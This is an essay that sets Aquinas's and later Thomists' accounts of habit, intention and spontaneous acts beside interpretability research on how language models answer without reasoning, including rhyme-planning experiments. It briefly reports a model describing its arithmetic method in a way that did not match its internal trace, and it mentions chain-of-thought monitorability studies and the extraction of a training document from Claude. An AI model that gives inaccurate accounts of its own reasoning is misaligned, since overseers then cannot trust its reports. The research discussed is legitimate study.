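Trained animals, by contrast, have a routine but cannot choose whether to use it. In *Whether there can be any habits*, which concerns the powers of sense, an objector argues that animals have these powers but lack will, which is part of the definition of habit. Aquinas answers that animals left to themselves act by instinct, but human reason can train them "by a sort of custom" to behave in particular ways. He quotes Augustine's remark that fear of pain keeps even savage beasts from what they most enjoy, and that we call them tame once they are used to this. To this extent animals have habits, but these are incomplete and not habits in the strict sense, because animals lack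 the "power of using or of refraining".

For Aquinas, a shepherd's patience is a habit because he can draw on it or set it aside. A sheepdog trained to lie down at the whistle lacks this control, even if it obeys more reliably than the shepherd keeps his temper. If it runs after a hare instead, one impulse has overcome another, but the dog has not considered the whistle and declined to act on it. Its training does embody a purpose, but that purpose belongs to the shepherd.

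Human sense powers, unlike those of other animals, can act at reason's command. Aquinas holds that the human sense appetite can have habits of temperance and courage, and that custom can make it easier for people to remember or imagine. A child practicing scales may go through much the same repetition as a dog learning to sit, but she can later use the skill for her own purposes.

### Sudden acts and the character behind them

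A habit exists before the occasion that calls for it, so it shows most clearly when the occasion comes without warning. Aquinas discusses this in *Free Choice*, the twenty-fourth question of *On Truth*, while considering how far people can avoid sin without grace. He says that something can happen in us "more or less by surprise" in two ways. A fit of anger or desire may arise before reason acts, and he counts these first movements as venial sins. Or a person may act suddenly from the inclination of a habit.

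For the second he relies on Aristotle, who says that staying calm in a sudden alarm is a better sign of courage than staying calm in a danger one saw coming. A person with time to prepare can reason his way to a brave act without being brave, but without that time he acts from habit. Suppose a cashier gives two customers too much change. One hands back the extra note as soon as she sees it. The other begins to put it away, remembers the camera above the till, and then hands it back. Both do the right thing, but the first customer gives better evidence of honesty because she returned the money without stopping to think.

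Aquinas adds, however, that an act done from virtue is not "altogether without deliberation", since a virtue is a habit of choosing. The virtuous person has already settled the end, so when something suited to it turns up, she chooses it immediately, unless further and more attentive deliberation prevents her. Unlike someone facing a hard decision, she does not need to deliberate further before choosing.

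The same holds for a bad end. A man in mortal sin has put some lesser good in the place of God. He may not yet have a vice, since one act of lust does not produce the habit of lust, but his will stays inclined toward that good until he turns back. When an opportunity suits his end, he pursues it at once, and Aquinas says that his speed does not excuse him. Mortal sin requires some deliberation, but it is enough that he judges the act to be mortally sinful and against God. "Deliberation" here may require only a single judgment, which a person can make in a moment, whereas in question 14 it means an inquiry into alternatives.

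That judgment would stop many people, but not this man, because he has already accepted being turned away from God and does not see it as a reason against the act. To refrain, he would have to keep thinking until he reached something he could not help seeing as evil, such as his own unhappiness. An embezzler who has accepted being a thief, for example, will not stop because he realizes he is stealing, but he might stop if he imagined his daughter at the trial. Aquinas thinks a man in this state can think this far on any one occasion but cannot keep it up, because nobody with ordinary cares can be so watchful for long. The next article is about people in a state of grace, who by contrast refuse a mortal sin as soon as they recognize it as one and would have to make an effort to consent.

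This helps explain a sign of imperfect consent that may otherwise look like an excuse. Prümmer and colleagues ask whether the penitent would have acted that way if he had thought about it beforehand. If not, the act probably came from a passing feeling that went against his settled intentions. If he would have done it anyway, his failure to stop and think made little difference. If two men shout the same curse equally fast, the one who has spent years cultivating his contempt for the other person cannot excuse himself by saying that the words came too quickly.

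### An intention that outlasts attention

Habits explain what a person is inclined to do, but not how inattentive behavior can serve a particular purpose. In article 6 of the first question of the First Part of the Second Part, Aquinas asks whether people will everything they will for the sake of their last end. An objector says that directing something to an end requires thinking about the end, and that nobody thinks about the last end in everything he does. Aquinas replies that the force of the first intention remains in later desires even when the person is not thinking of it, just as a traveler does not have to think about his destination at every step. The Latin for "force" is *virtus*, and later theologians use the term "virtual intention" for an earlier intention that still directs an act although the person no longer has it in mind.

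A man sets out for the market and spends the whole walk thinking about a quarrel with his brother. He is still walking to the market on purpose. If a road is closed he finds another, and if a neighbor asks where he is going he can tell her. But if it is Saturday and he absentmindedly takes the turning to his office, as he does on weekdays, the intention he formed that morning explains the rest of the walk but not this turning. The turning looks more like the man stroking his beard. A virtual intention must still be at work in the act, not just have been formed earlier.

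Thomists need an idea like this to say that every deliberate individual act is good or bad. Garrigou-Lagrange, in *Human Acts*, says that such an act is bad unless the person does it "at least virtually for a good end". Without the word "virtually", eating lunch would be bad unless the person kept a good purpose in mind throughout. The idea also explains why the nurse who talks while bandaging does not drop to the manualists' middle grade of act merely because she is talking, although Prümmer and colleagues call that grade less perfect for lack of complete attention. She knew what she was doing when she began, and that knowledge and intention still guide her hands.

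Prayer is a harder case because attention seems central to it. Aquinas distinguishes three effects of prayer in the Second Part of the Second Part, question 83, article 13. The original intention to pray is enough for the prayer to have merit and to obtain what the person asks for, even if the mind later wanders. Without that intention, the prayer has neither effect. The third effect, spiritual refreshment of the mind, requires attention during the prayer. So a woman who kneels to pray for her sick son and finds herself planning the week's meals has still prayed for him, but she has missed some of the good the prayer could have done her.

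Aquinas also distinguishes three things a person might attend to in prayer: the words, so as not to get them wrong; their meaning; or God and the thing one is praying for. The last is the most necessary, and he says that even uneducated people are capable of it. Someone can therefore pray well in Latin she does not understand. Letting one's mind wander on purpose is a sin and deprives the prayer of its fruit. This limits how far an earlier intention can carry a later act, because a person who deliberately turns to something else has formed a new intention that competes with the old one.

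In the Third Part, question 64, article 8, Aquinas applies the same reasoning to a priest who is thinking about something else while he baptizes. Because the priest is a living instrument of Christ, he must intend to do what the Church does. Aquinas holds that the sacrament is valid if the priest had that intention when he came to baptize, even if his mind then drifts. The priest should try hard to keep his mind on what he is doing, but this is not entirely in his power, since even people who very much want to concentrate find themselves thinking of other things. Aquinas calls the lasting intention "habitual". Later theologians call it "virtual", and use "habitual" for an intention that a person has never withdrawn but that no longer influences what he does.

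An earlier intention can make an inattentive act the person's own and can make it count as an act of a certain kind, such as a baptism. One advantage of this doctrine is that a family at a baptism need not worry about whether the priest is concentrating. The doctrine is fairly modest, since Aquinas does not say that the earlier intention makes the act as good as an attentive one.

### Free acts without a moment of choice

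The Dominican philosopher Anselm Ramelow, in *Delimiting Freedom* (2023), extends this way of thinking to automatic behavior in general. He begins with the experiments of the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist or wiggle a finger whenever they liked within thirty seconds, without planning ahead. They noted the position of a dot on a fast clock when they first felt the urge to move. Brain activity that Libet called the readiness potential started about 350 to 500 milliseconds before the moment they reported. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

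Ramelow objects that Libet's instructions excluded deliberation, which is a necessary condition of a free choice, and that the subjects had already chosen freely when they agreed to take part and let an urge move the finger. He compares them to a man who hears the alarm, decides to get up, stays in bed for a while, and then finds himself standing without quite knowing how it happened. Something in his circulation may have set off the movement, but his decision governed it. This reply shows that an act may still carry out a choice when no conscious choice comes immediately before it. It does not defeat determinism by itself, since a determinist can ask what caused the decision to get up. Ramelow argues against determinism separately, for example by claiming that scientists must be free to follow reasons if their conclusions are to count as science.

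His other examples are more familiar. Tennis players rely on trained reflexes because they would miss the ball if they had to decide on every muscle movement, yet nobody says that they play against their will. A speaker decides to express a thought but does not will each word separately. A shopper choosing between two equally good jars of peanut butter reasonably follows a whim. Ramelow thinks that an ordinary day contains few conscious, deliberate choices, and that a wise person who tried to choose everything consciously would lose freedom, because no attention would be left for anything important.

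Ramelow says that people rightly own their routines because the routines rest on earlier choices. This fits a route to work better than it fits an accent, or a way of greeting strangers, that someone picked up from her parents before she could choose anything. Ramelow himself claims an initial choice only "in many cases", and he treats some acts differently. A hungry person usually eats without deliberating and will give a reason if asked. According to Ramelow, she is making explicit a reason that was already implied, because eating when hungry is sensible. She is not confabulating, which would mean inventing a reason after the fact. The distinction is plausible but hard to apply from outside, because an invented reason can sound just as sensible, and Ramelow offers no way of telling the two apart in a doubtful case.

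The moral theologian Germain Grisez gives a fuller account of acts that do not follow from an earlier choice. In *Christian Moral Principles*, he complains that the usual division into human acts and acts of man leaves out spontaneous acts. In his chapter *The Voluntary*, he says that people have a basic, natural interest in goods such as health, knowledge and harmony with others. When they think of a definite way to realize one of these goods, they spontaneously will to go ahead, and they do so if nothing prevents them. Here Grisez cites Aquinas's article on the scribe.

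Grisez's main examples are children under about six. A sick child swallows bitter medicine because he understands that it will make him better. A small girl, tired on a family hike, keeps walking because her parents have told her there are swings at the lunch stop. Unlike animals, these children act on purpose for goods they understand. But Grisez thinks they cannot yet choose, because choosing requires holding two incompatible possibilities in mind and comparing them. So when three-year-old Stephen swipes his baby sister's bottle, he is "naughty, not immoral". In an appendix to the chapter, Grisez gives small children a real responsibility, different from a pet's, though not moral responsibility in the full sense. Otherwise, he argues, praising and blaming them would make no sense.

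Adults also act spontaneously much of the time, but these acts have moral significance because adults can notice them and take control. An adult who could and should have stopped to choose has some responsibility for not doing so. This explains the accent and the manner of greeting strangers better than Ramelow's appeal to earlier choices does. A man who learned a sneering tone from his father did not choose it, but at forty he can notice himself using it.

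Grisez also describes people who go beyond what they chose without choosing again, which he calls executive willing. In his example, a gangster named Ma Fia decides to burn down a rival's warehouse for revenge. While setting the fire, she discovers to her delight that the rival is inside, and she carries on. Grisez says she kills him voluntarily and is responsible for his death, although she never chose to kill him, because he keeps "choice" for cases where the person is aware of real alternatives. Aquinas might well say that she did choose it. On his account, choice needs a judgment but not always an inquiry, and since she has already fixed on revenge as her end, she could choose this means to it the moment she saw it. Neither account treats her failure to stop and think as an excuse.

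Acts that follow a divine inspiration, as Garrigou-Lagrange describes them, begin outside the person. He attributes them to the gifts of the Holy Ghost rather than to prudence, which presupposes step-by-step deliberation. In his terms they come from operating grace, in which God moves the will, rather than from cooperating grace, in which the will, once moved, also moves itself. An example might be a prisoner on trial for his faith who answers the judges at once with words he had not prepared. Anyone who does not accept divine inspiration will not accept the example, but it shows how little a Thomist may require for an act to be free.

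### Habits that work against the will

Although habit can make an act more the person's own, an ingrained habit can also reduce freedom, as the manualists agree and the experience of drinkers, compulsive gamblers and people who cannot stop swearing suggests. *Theological and Psychiatric Aspects of Habitual Sin*, a paper read to the Catholic Theological Society of America in the later 1950s, reports that moral theologians unanimously held that acts done under the influence of a sinful habit are less free. They were unwilling to presume that habit normally excuses a person from mortal sin, and the speaker agreed with them. But he found their tests vague, since a phrase like "when the influence of the habit is very strong" does not help a confessor much.

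Under the common teaching, a person's responsibility for habitual acts depends on whether he resists the habit. Suppose a man became a heavy drinker through his own fault, then repented and sincerely resolved to use effective means to stop. From then on, the habit itself is involuntary and sinless. If he drinks again, he no longer answers for it through its cause, the earlier choices that formed the habit, and the confessor has to judge the lapse by how much control he had at the time. The rule implies that a man who has never repented of the habit or tried to break it still answers for his drinking through its cause, even if it is just as automatic, because he is content to leave the habit in place.

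This can be squared with Aquinas's account. For him, a habit is something a person uses when he wills, and the man who fights his drinking is not using it that way. His drinking is closer to a custom that has taken hold of him. Aquinas also holds that even a bad habit does not leave a person helpless. In a reply in *De veritate* (*On Truth*), he discusses Augustine's comparison of the sinner's will to a crooked leg, which makes a man limp. The leg limps at every step because it cannot decide whether to use its crookedness, but the will can decide whether to use a bad habit, so a person can still act against it, though with difficulty. But he cannot go for long without acting on it while the habit lasts.

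Most manuals explained the loss of freedom by what happens to the intellect. Habit distracts the person or clouds his judgment, so that he does not properly notice that the act is wrong. The speaker thought this did not account for penitents who say that they knew perfectly well and could not stop. He turned to a 1941 decision of the Roman Rota, a church court, about whether a man had been capable of consenting to marriage. The judge, Arthur Wynen, distinguished conceptual knowledge of what a thing is from evaluative knowledge of what it is worth. A five-year-old who sets fire to his father's hayloft knows what hay and fire are, but he can weigh the act only as childish naughtiness, so he answers only for that. An adult normally has both kinds of knowledge and is fully accountable if he ignores the second. The speaker suggested that habit may temporarily suspend a person's evaluative knowledge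 but not his conceptual knowledge. The drinker could then say truthfully that he knew it was a sin, although the knowledge had no weight with him at the time.

The speaker went further and argued that an impulse may be so strong that a person carries out the act with no act of will, even though he sees clearly that it is wrong. It would then be only an act of a man, like a convulsion. The speaker quoted John Ford, a Jesuit moral theologian, on alcoholics who give in because they find the pain of resisting intolerable. He meant that sometimes a person is physically unable to go on resisting. He did not mean that the pain makes drinking permissible, and he held that the duty to struggle against the impulse remains.

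The speaker's position on this point is hard to reconcile with *De veritate*, where Aquinas says that even the most vehement desire "can still be resisted, though only with difficulty". The speaker appealed to a different text, in which Aquinas says that the will is not bound to follow passion so far as reason remains free. He read this as a claim about acts of the will, which leaves open whether some outward acts happen without one. That is a fair reading, but his evidence that such acts occur among ordinary people with bad habits is mostly their own testimony. A drinker who says "I could resist no longer" may have been unable to resist the impulse, or may have eventually stopped resisting it, and he may not know which.

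## What happens when a language model answers without reasoning first

Any comparison between a direct answer and the acts of a scribe, a drinker or a dog has to fit what the program does between receiving a question and printing a reply. Engineers know the outline of this process exactly because they wrote the code for it. They know much less about what the network computes, because its parameters were learned in training rather than written by hand. Most of the evidence on what it computes dates from 2025 and 2026.

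### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists in steps called layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and lists of 2,304 numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) distinguishes attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, from MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers, which process the information at each position. In "She packed the vase in straw because it was fragile", attention can bring information about the vase to the position of "it", and the MLP layer can then combine the two. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

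For a text of a given length, an ordinary transformer does the same amount of computation for each new token, whether the user wants the capital of France or a proof. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, quote the skeptical inference that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They reply that such a system could still do simpler, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak.

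In some newer designs, the amount of computation per token is not fixed. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so its developers can increase its computation without making it write more text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two such models on eight tasks. On most tasks, the length of the written reasoning stayed about the same when the number of loops changed.

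Even one ordinary pass can contain several steps. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute network that approximates the MLP layers with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened which others. They tested the resulting hypothesis by suppressing or boosting features in the original model and seeing how its output changed.

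In one test, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The trace showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to favor Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". The model also had a parallel shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but the swap shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

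To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of features to estimate the total at about 92 and another to apply a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match the trace.

Newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some design changes.

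### Drawing a token

The routine that selects each token is a few lines of ordinary code outside the network. If it always takes the most likely token, the same question gets the same reply, except when small variations in the hardware change it. Chatbots commonly draw at random instead. Besides the temperature, developers often use a setting called top-p, which removes the unlikely tokens before the draw. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%. With top-p at 90%, the program keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%. Here those are the first two, which it rescales to about 78% and 22%.

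Developers exclude unlikely tokens because small risks add up. If every draw had a 1% chance of picking a token that did not fit, a 400-token reply would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one.

A single random draw can also determine the rest of a reply. Suppose someone describes a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, and the model's first pass gives "Yes" a 60% probability and "No" 40%. If the model draws "No", its later passes take that word as input, and it will most likely add reasons for it. If the same person asks again a minute later, the model may draw "Yes" and support that just as fluently.

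For this reason, researchers rarely rely on a single reply. Maar and colleagues generated 50 continuations of each test line, and Lindsey and colleagues used 500 samples per experiment to estimate the most likely endings of a line of verse. Repeated sampling lets researchers measure a tendency, such as ending a line with a certain rhyme six times out of ten.

This loop has no step that checks the reply before the user sees it. The program cannot delete a token it has drawn, although it can go on to write "Actually, that is wrong". A developer who wants a check has to add one, such as a second program that screens the text or a further prompt instructing the model to criticize its draft.

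Developers can also switch reasoning traces on or off, and users cannot always tell whether a model has produced one, since an answer shown without a trace may still have followed a long one. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists several companies' disclosures as of May 2026, some Anthropic models determine for each request whether to reason first and how much, and some hide the trace by default. OpenAI supplied summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves.

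Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found no sign that the later layers of a pass check the earlier ones in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. Once the early layers had fixed an answer, certain attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) carried it through to the output. No later layer reversed it, even when it was wrong. This was a single-author study of two small models, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones.

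However, a forward pass can keep an immediate response from becoming the output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3 to evaluate. The features that respond to "4 + 5" push by default toward printing 9. But other features responded to the remaining step in the expression, and the network used the 9 in the multiplication and printed 27. All of this happened before the model produced an answer, so it differs from reviewing a finished one.

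### What training leaves in the model

After its first stage of training, a model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Further training on good examples and ratings makes an answer the more likely continuation.

Anthropic adds written principles to this training. According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own replies using those principles, so the company does not depend solely on human feedback. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company also uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

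In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer text. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, and explains the rules it keeps, including an absolute ban on helping anyone build biological weapons. Its stated aim is for the model to understand its situation so well that it could have written the rules itself, and could find the best action in cases the rules did not anticipate. Suppose a developer trained a model on the bare rule that it must recommend a doctor whenever a user mentions pain. The model might tell a nurse who wanted help wording a leaflet on backache to see a doctor. The hope is that a model trained on the reason for the rule would recognize that the reason does not apply to her.

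The model does not look these principles up when it answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of that model's system prompt. Training on the document changed the model's parameters, which it uses in every pass, whatever the question. Weiss's discovery is evidence that the model can recite the document, but not that it behaves as the document recommends.

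A language model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, so the tendencies it acquired in training affect every reply from the first token. A curt question gets a polite answer because training has made polite openings probable and rude ones very improbable. Repeated answers to the same question vary far more in wording than in manner. The preceding text can still change these probabilities considerably, as when a user asks for an answer in the voice of a pirate.

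Further training also seems to affect more than a model's manner. Maar and colleagues compared the original and further-trained versions of nearly all their models on rhyming couplets. The further-trained versions rhymed more consistently and scored higher on measures of how much the words in the middle of a line prepared for its rhyme.

### A rhyme that comes before the line

A language model produces one token at a time, and it may either improvise, picking each word without preparing for later ones, or plan ahead. Rhyme is a good test of which it does, because a poet who thinks of the rhyme only on reaching the last word will often find that no rhyming word makes sense there. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses "planning" to mean only that an internal representation of a future word is active earlier in the text and influences the words that lead up to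 it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit". Suppressing both candidates and boosting a feature for "green" made "green" more likely as the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other position. The "rabbit" features also shaped the middle of the line by favoring a comparison, which led the model to write "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and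 the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote of "the meadow's verdant green".

The study has considerable limits. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts, and they chose the published cases from these successes. The substitute network only approximates the model, and it uses the model's attention patterns without explaining them. Maar and colleagues add that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the work, because the model is proprietary.

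### How far other models prepare

Several groups have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. They agree that a direct answer can depend on words that have not yet appeared, but disagree about how much of the text does.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and a model cannot reliably choose "an" unless something about "accountant" is already influencing its choice. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting those features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model wrongly favored "a", multiplying the features by five often corrected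 it.

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word does two things. It must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may well represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas". But a writer who didn't know the capital would also put "is" next, so the representation of Austin has not shaped the words leading up to it.

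Rhyming couplets met only the first requirement. The larger Qwen models represented the rhyme at the end of the first line. When the researchers altered that representation, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without the change the models rhymed about 60% of the time. But the words in the middle of the altered line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the middle words of the original line did. The models seemed to start the second line with little preparation and to retrieve the rhyming sound only near the end. In a small share of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

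Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines with that sound. They then added the difference between two of these averages at a single position to push the model from one rhyme toward another. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

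To test whether the middle of a line prepares for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. If the second line was written to lead to "trick", a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" should supply that word more often than chance. Every model beat chance, and lines written after a push toward a new rhyme led to it about as well as unaltered lines led to the old one. With questions, a push toward a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

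The results may differ partly because the interventions did. Hanna and Ameisen altered only the features they could identify as rhyme sounds, and they admit they missed many. Maar and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of activity at the end of the first line, which may carry more than the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown its "rabbit" features. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the activity at that point, and the probes succeeded in the largest models of three families. The researchers then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme, which it did 63% of the time at the most effective layer. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B changed their rhyme only when the researchers altered the last word of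 the first line.

So most of these models seem to refer back to the word "light" as they write the second line, and only Gemma 3 27B seems to store information about the rhyme at the end of the first. Neither method requires the model to have picked "night" in advance. In the experiment by Maar and colleagues, a push at the last word of the first line may amount to giving the model a different word to rhyme with. Their results therefore show that the rhyme influences the line, but not that the model had settled on a particular word before starting it. Jacopin at first reported a close match to the Anthropic result in two small models, but a revised version of the paper from July 2026 states that changes at the line break have no effect in them. The effective position was the last token before the model began to write.

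Anthropic has since returned to the question with natural language autoencoders, which use one component to translate a model's internal activity into a written description and a second to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion*, the descriptions show the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the couplet with "rabbit". This evidence is weaker than evidence from an intervention, because a description that permits a good reconstruction can still include information that doesn't affect the output.

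Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku found both "rabbit" and "habit" present at the line break, and showed that the second word could replace the first when the first was suppressed. They did not show that the network compared the two. *Before the Choice* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for problems with several correct solutions, where researchers have used probes to find information about unused solutions inside models. A model may hold that information because it worked out the consequences of each alternative, or merely because it represents how the parts of the problem are related. The probe may also have learned to reconstruct the alternatives from other clues. These explanations can all be true at once.

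Planning of every kind increased with the size of the model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first stage of training does little to encourage planning, because after each wrong guess the model receives the correct word and continues from there. Later training on a model's own replies may encourage it more, since a bad start then makes the rest of the reply worse. They did not test this hypothesis.

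Most direct answers are ordinary prose, for which the evidence of planning is much thinner. As a control, Ma and Rui had three models continue passages from a large collection of general text and trained probes to predict upcoming words. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. The probes did far better on the couplets, where the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break. The control tested only the prediction of particular words, so a model might still represent the general direction of a paragraph. Other researchers have tried to read the topic of a coming paragraph from a model's internal activity, and have taken success as proof of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a program that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which has no need to plan.

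## Which kind of act an unreflective answer resembles

Two people can give the same quick answer and perform different kinds of act, depending on what each noticed and intended. It helps to understand this variation in people before classifying a model's direct answer.

### A pharmacist and two painkillers

A customer asks a pharmacist, "Can I take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together?" The pharmacist says, "Yes, those are fine together," which is true for most healthy adults who keep to the doses on the packets. The pharmacist might give this answer in at least three states of mind.

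She may be on call and half asleep when the phone rings at three in the morning. She mumbles the sentence, goes back to sleep, and at breakfast is not sure whether anyone rang. Or she may be at the counter, counting tablets for another prescription. She has answered this question hundreds of times and keeps counting while she speaks. Or she may put the tablets down, ask what other medicines the customer takes, hear that there are none, and then say the same five words.

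When she stops to check, her reply is a full human act, since she has inquired and judged and could have advised against it. Her reply on the phone is semi-deliberate, and her poor memory of it is one of the signs of partial advertence that McHugh and Callan list. Her reply at the counter is like the scribe's lettering, because she already knows the answer from her art but still advises the customer on purpose.

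The three replies are easier to tell apart when they are wrong. Suppose the customer asked about ibuprofen and naproxen, two related drugs that are more likely to cause stomach bleeding when taken together. The pharmacist on the phone has given dangerous advice, but with so little awareness that her fault is light, unless she is to blame for her condition because she drank while on call. The pharmacist at the counter has a weaker excuse, because nothing impaired her and she should have noticed that this was not the usual question.

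The customer could instead ask a chatbot that answers without a reasoning trace. It prints, "Yes, most adults can take ibuprofen and acetaminophen together," perhaps with a line about doses. The reply comes quickly and nothing visible precedes it, which is equally consistent with the pharmacist's answer on the phone and the pharmacist's answer at the counter. It is also consistent with an absent-minded act like stroking a beard, as when the pharmacist murmurs "mm, yes" to a voice behind her without noticing that she has been asked a question. It is consistent with printed text too, since the leaflet in the box may contain the same sentence.

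### Hounds, clocks and saws

The leaflet's advice is sensible although the leaflet chose nothing, and Aquinas thinks that much of the order in the world is like this. In question 13, which New Advent publishes in English as *Choice, which is an act of the will*, he asks whether animals can choose. An objector describes a hound chasing a stag to a crossroads. The hound sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned that the stag must have gone that way.

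Aquinas accepts this description of the hound but denies that it is reasoning. When reason moves a thing, he says, the order of that reason appears in the thing's movement, even if the thing itself has no reason. His examples are the archer's arrow, clocks and "all engines put together by the art of man". Natural things are related to God's art as clocks are to human art, so the hound's cleverness is evidence of God's mind.

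Aquinas adds a sign that animals do not choose, which is that all animals of one nature act in the same way. A chatbot may word its reply to the same question differently each time and sometimes answer no, but this variety comes from the random draw of a token after each pass through the model, so it does not show that the chatbot chooses. Keshet (2026) argues on these grounds in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that randomness makes an output less predictable without giving it an author.

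A model resembles a clock in that it keeps working after its makers have finished with it. But a clockmaker knows what each wheel is for, whereas nobody wrote code about ibuprofen, and researchers need experiments to find out how a network reaches even simple answers. The developers are more like dog breeders, who can produce a good retriever without knowing how its brain works, although breeders start with an animal that already wants things.

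Aquinas treats tools in use slightly differently in *Whether the minister's intention is required for the validity of a sacrament?* (CCEL), the article about the priest whose mind wanders during a baptism. An objector says that the priest is only an instrument, and that the quality of a piece of work depends on the intention of whoever uses the instrument. Aquinas replies that this is true of an inanimate instrument, which has no intention, only the motion the principal agent gives it, as a carpenter's arm moves a saw. The priest is an animate instrument who also moves himself, because his own will moves his limbs, so he needs an intention. Carragher (2008), in *Intention of the Minister as Substantive Element of Baptism*, concludes that there is no sacrament unless the minister performs a human act.

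A pharmacist filling a doctor's prescription is an animate instrument in roughly this sense. She carries out the doctor's plan, but by her own will, and she can refuse if the dose looks dangerous. The printer that makes the bottle's label is an inanimate instrument.

The same article explains that an intention is necessary because something with many possible uses needs something else to fix it to one. People pour water on each other to get clean, for their health or for fun, and the minister's intention, which his words express, makes this particular washing a baptism. The sentence about painkillers also has more than one use. It is advice when a pharmacist says it to her customer and a line of dialogue when an actress says it on stage. A model will produce it both in reply to a patient and in a scene that a novelist has requested. The text that follows will suit a consultation in one case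 and a story in the other, but the intention to use the sentence in that way was the patient's or the novelist's.

### Four questions about the answer

The acts in the pharmacy differ in whether the agent grasped an end, whether the agent could have checked the act, whether an earlier intention still influences it, and whether it shows a settled disposition.

| Act | End grasped? | Could be checked? | Earlier intention at work? | Settled disposition? |
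|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murmuring "mm, yes" to an unheard question (absent-minded) | An image at most | Only once she notices | No | A mannerism at most |
| Answering half asleep (semi-deliberate) | Dimly | To a degree | Faintly, if at all | Unclear |
| Answering while counting tablets (skilled) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The leaflet (operation of an instrument) | By its writer | By its writer | Its writer's only | A fixed text, which it cannot use or withhold |

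The best reason to say that a model grasps an end in a direct answer comes from the experiments on rhyme, in which a word still to come influenced the words before it. This puts the model beyond an arrow, which contains nothing that represents its target. However, a thermostat also represents a target, the temperature on its dial, and few people would say that it wants the room to be warm. Even a dog's imperfect knowledge of an end draws it to its food. The end of the pharmacist's advice is to relieve the customer's headache without harming her. A network may well represent headaches and stomach bleeding, but the rhyme experiments do not show that anything in it inclines it toward relieving the headache and away from causing the bleeding.

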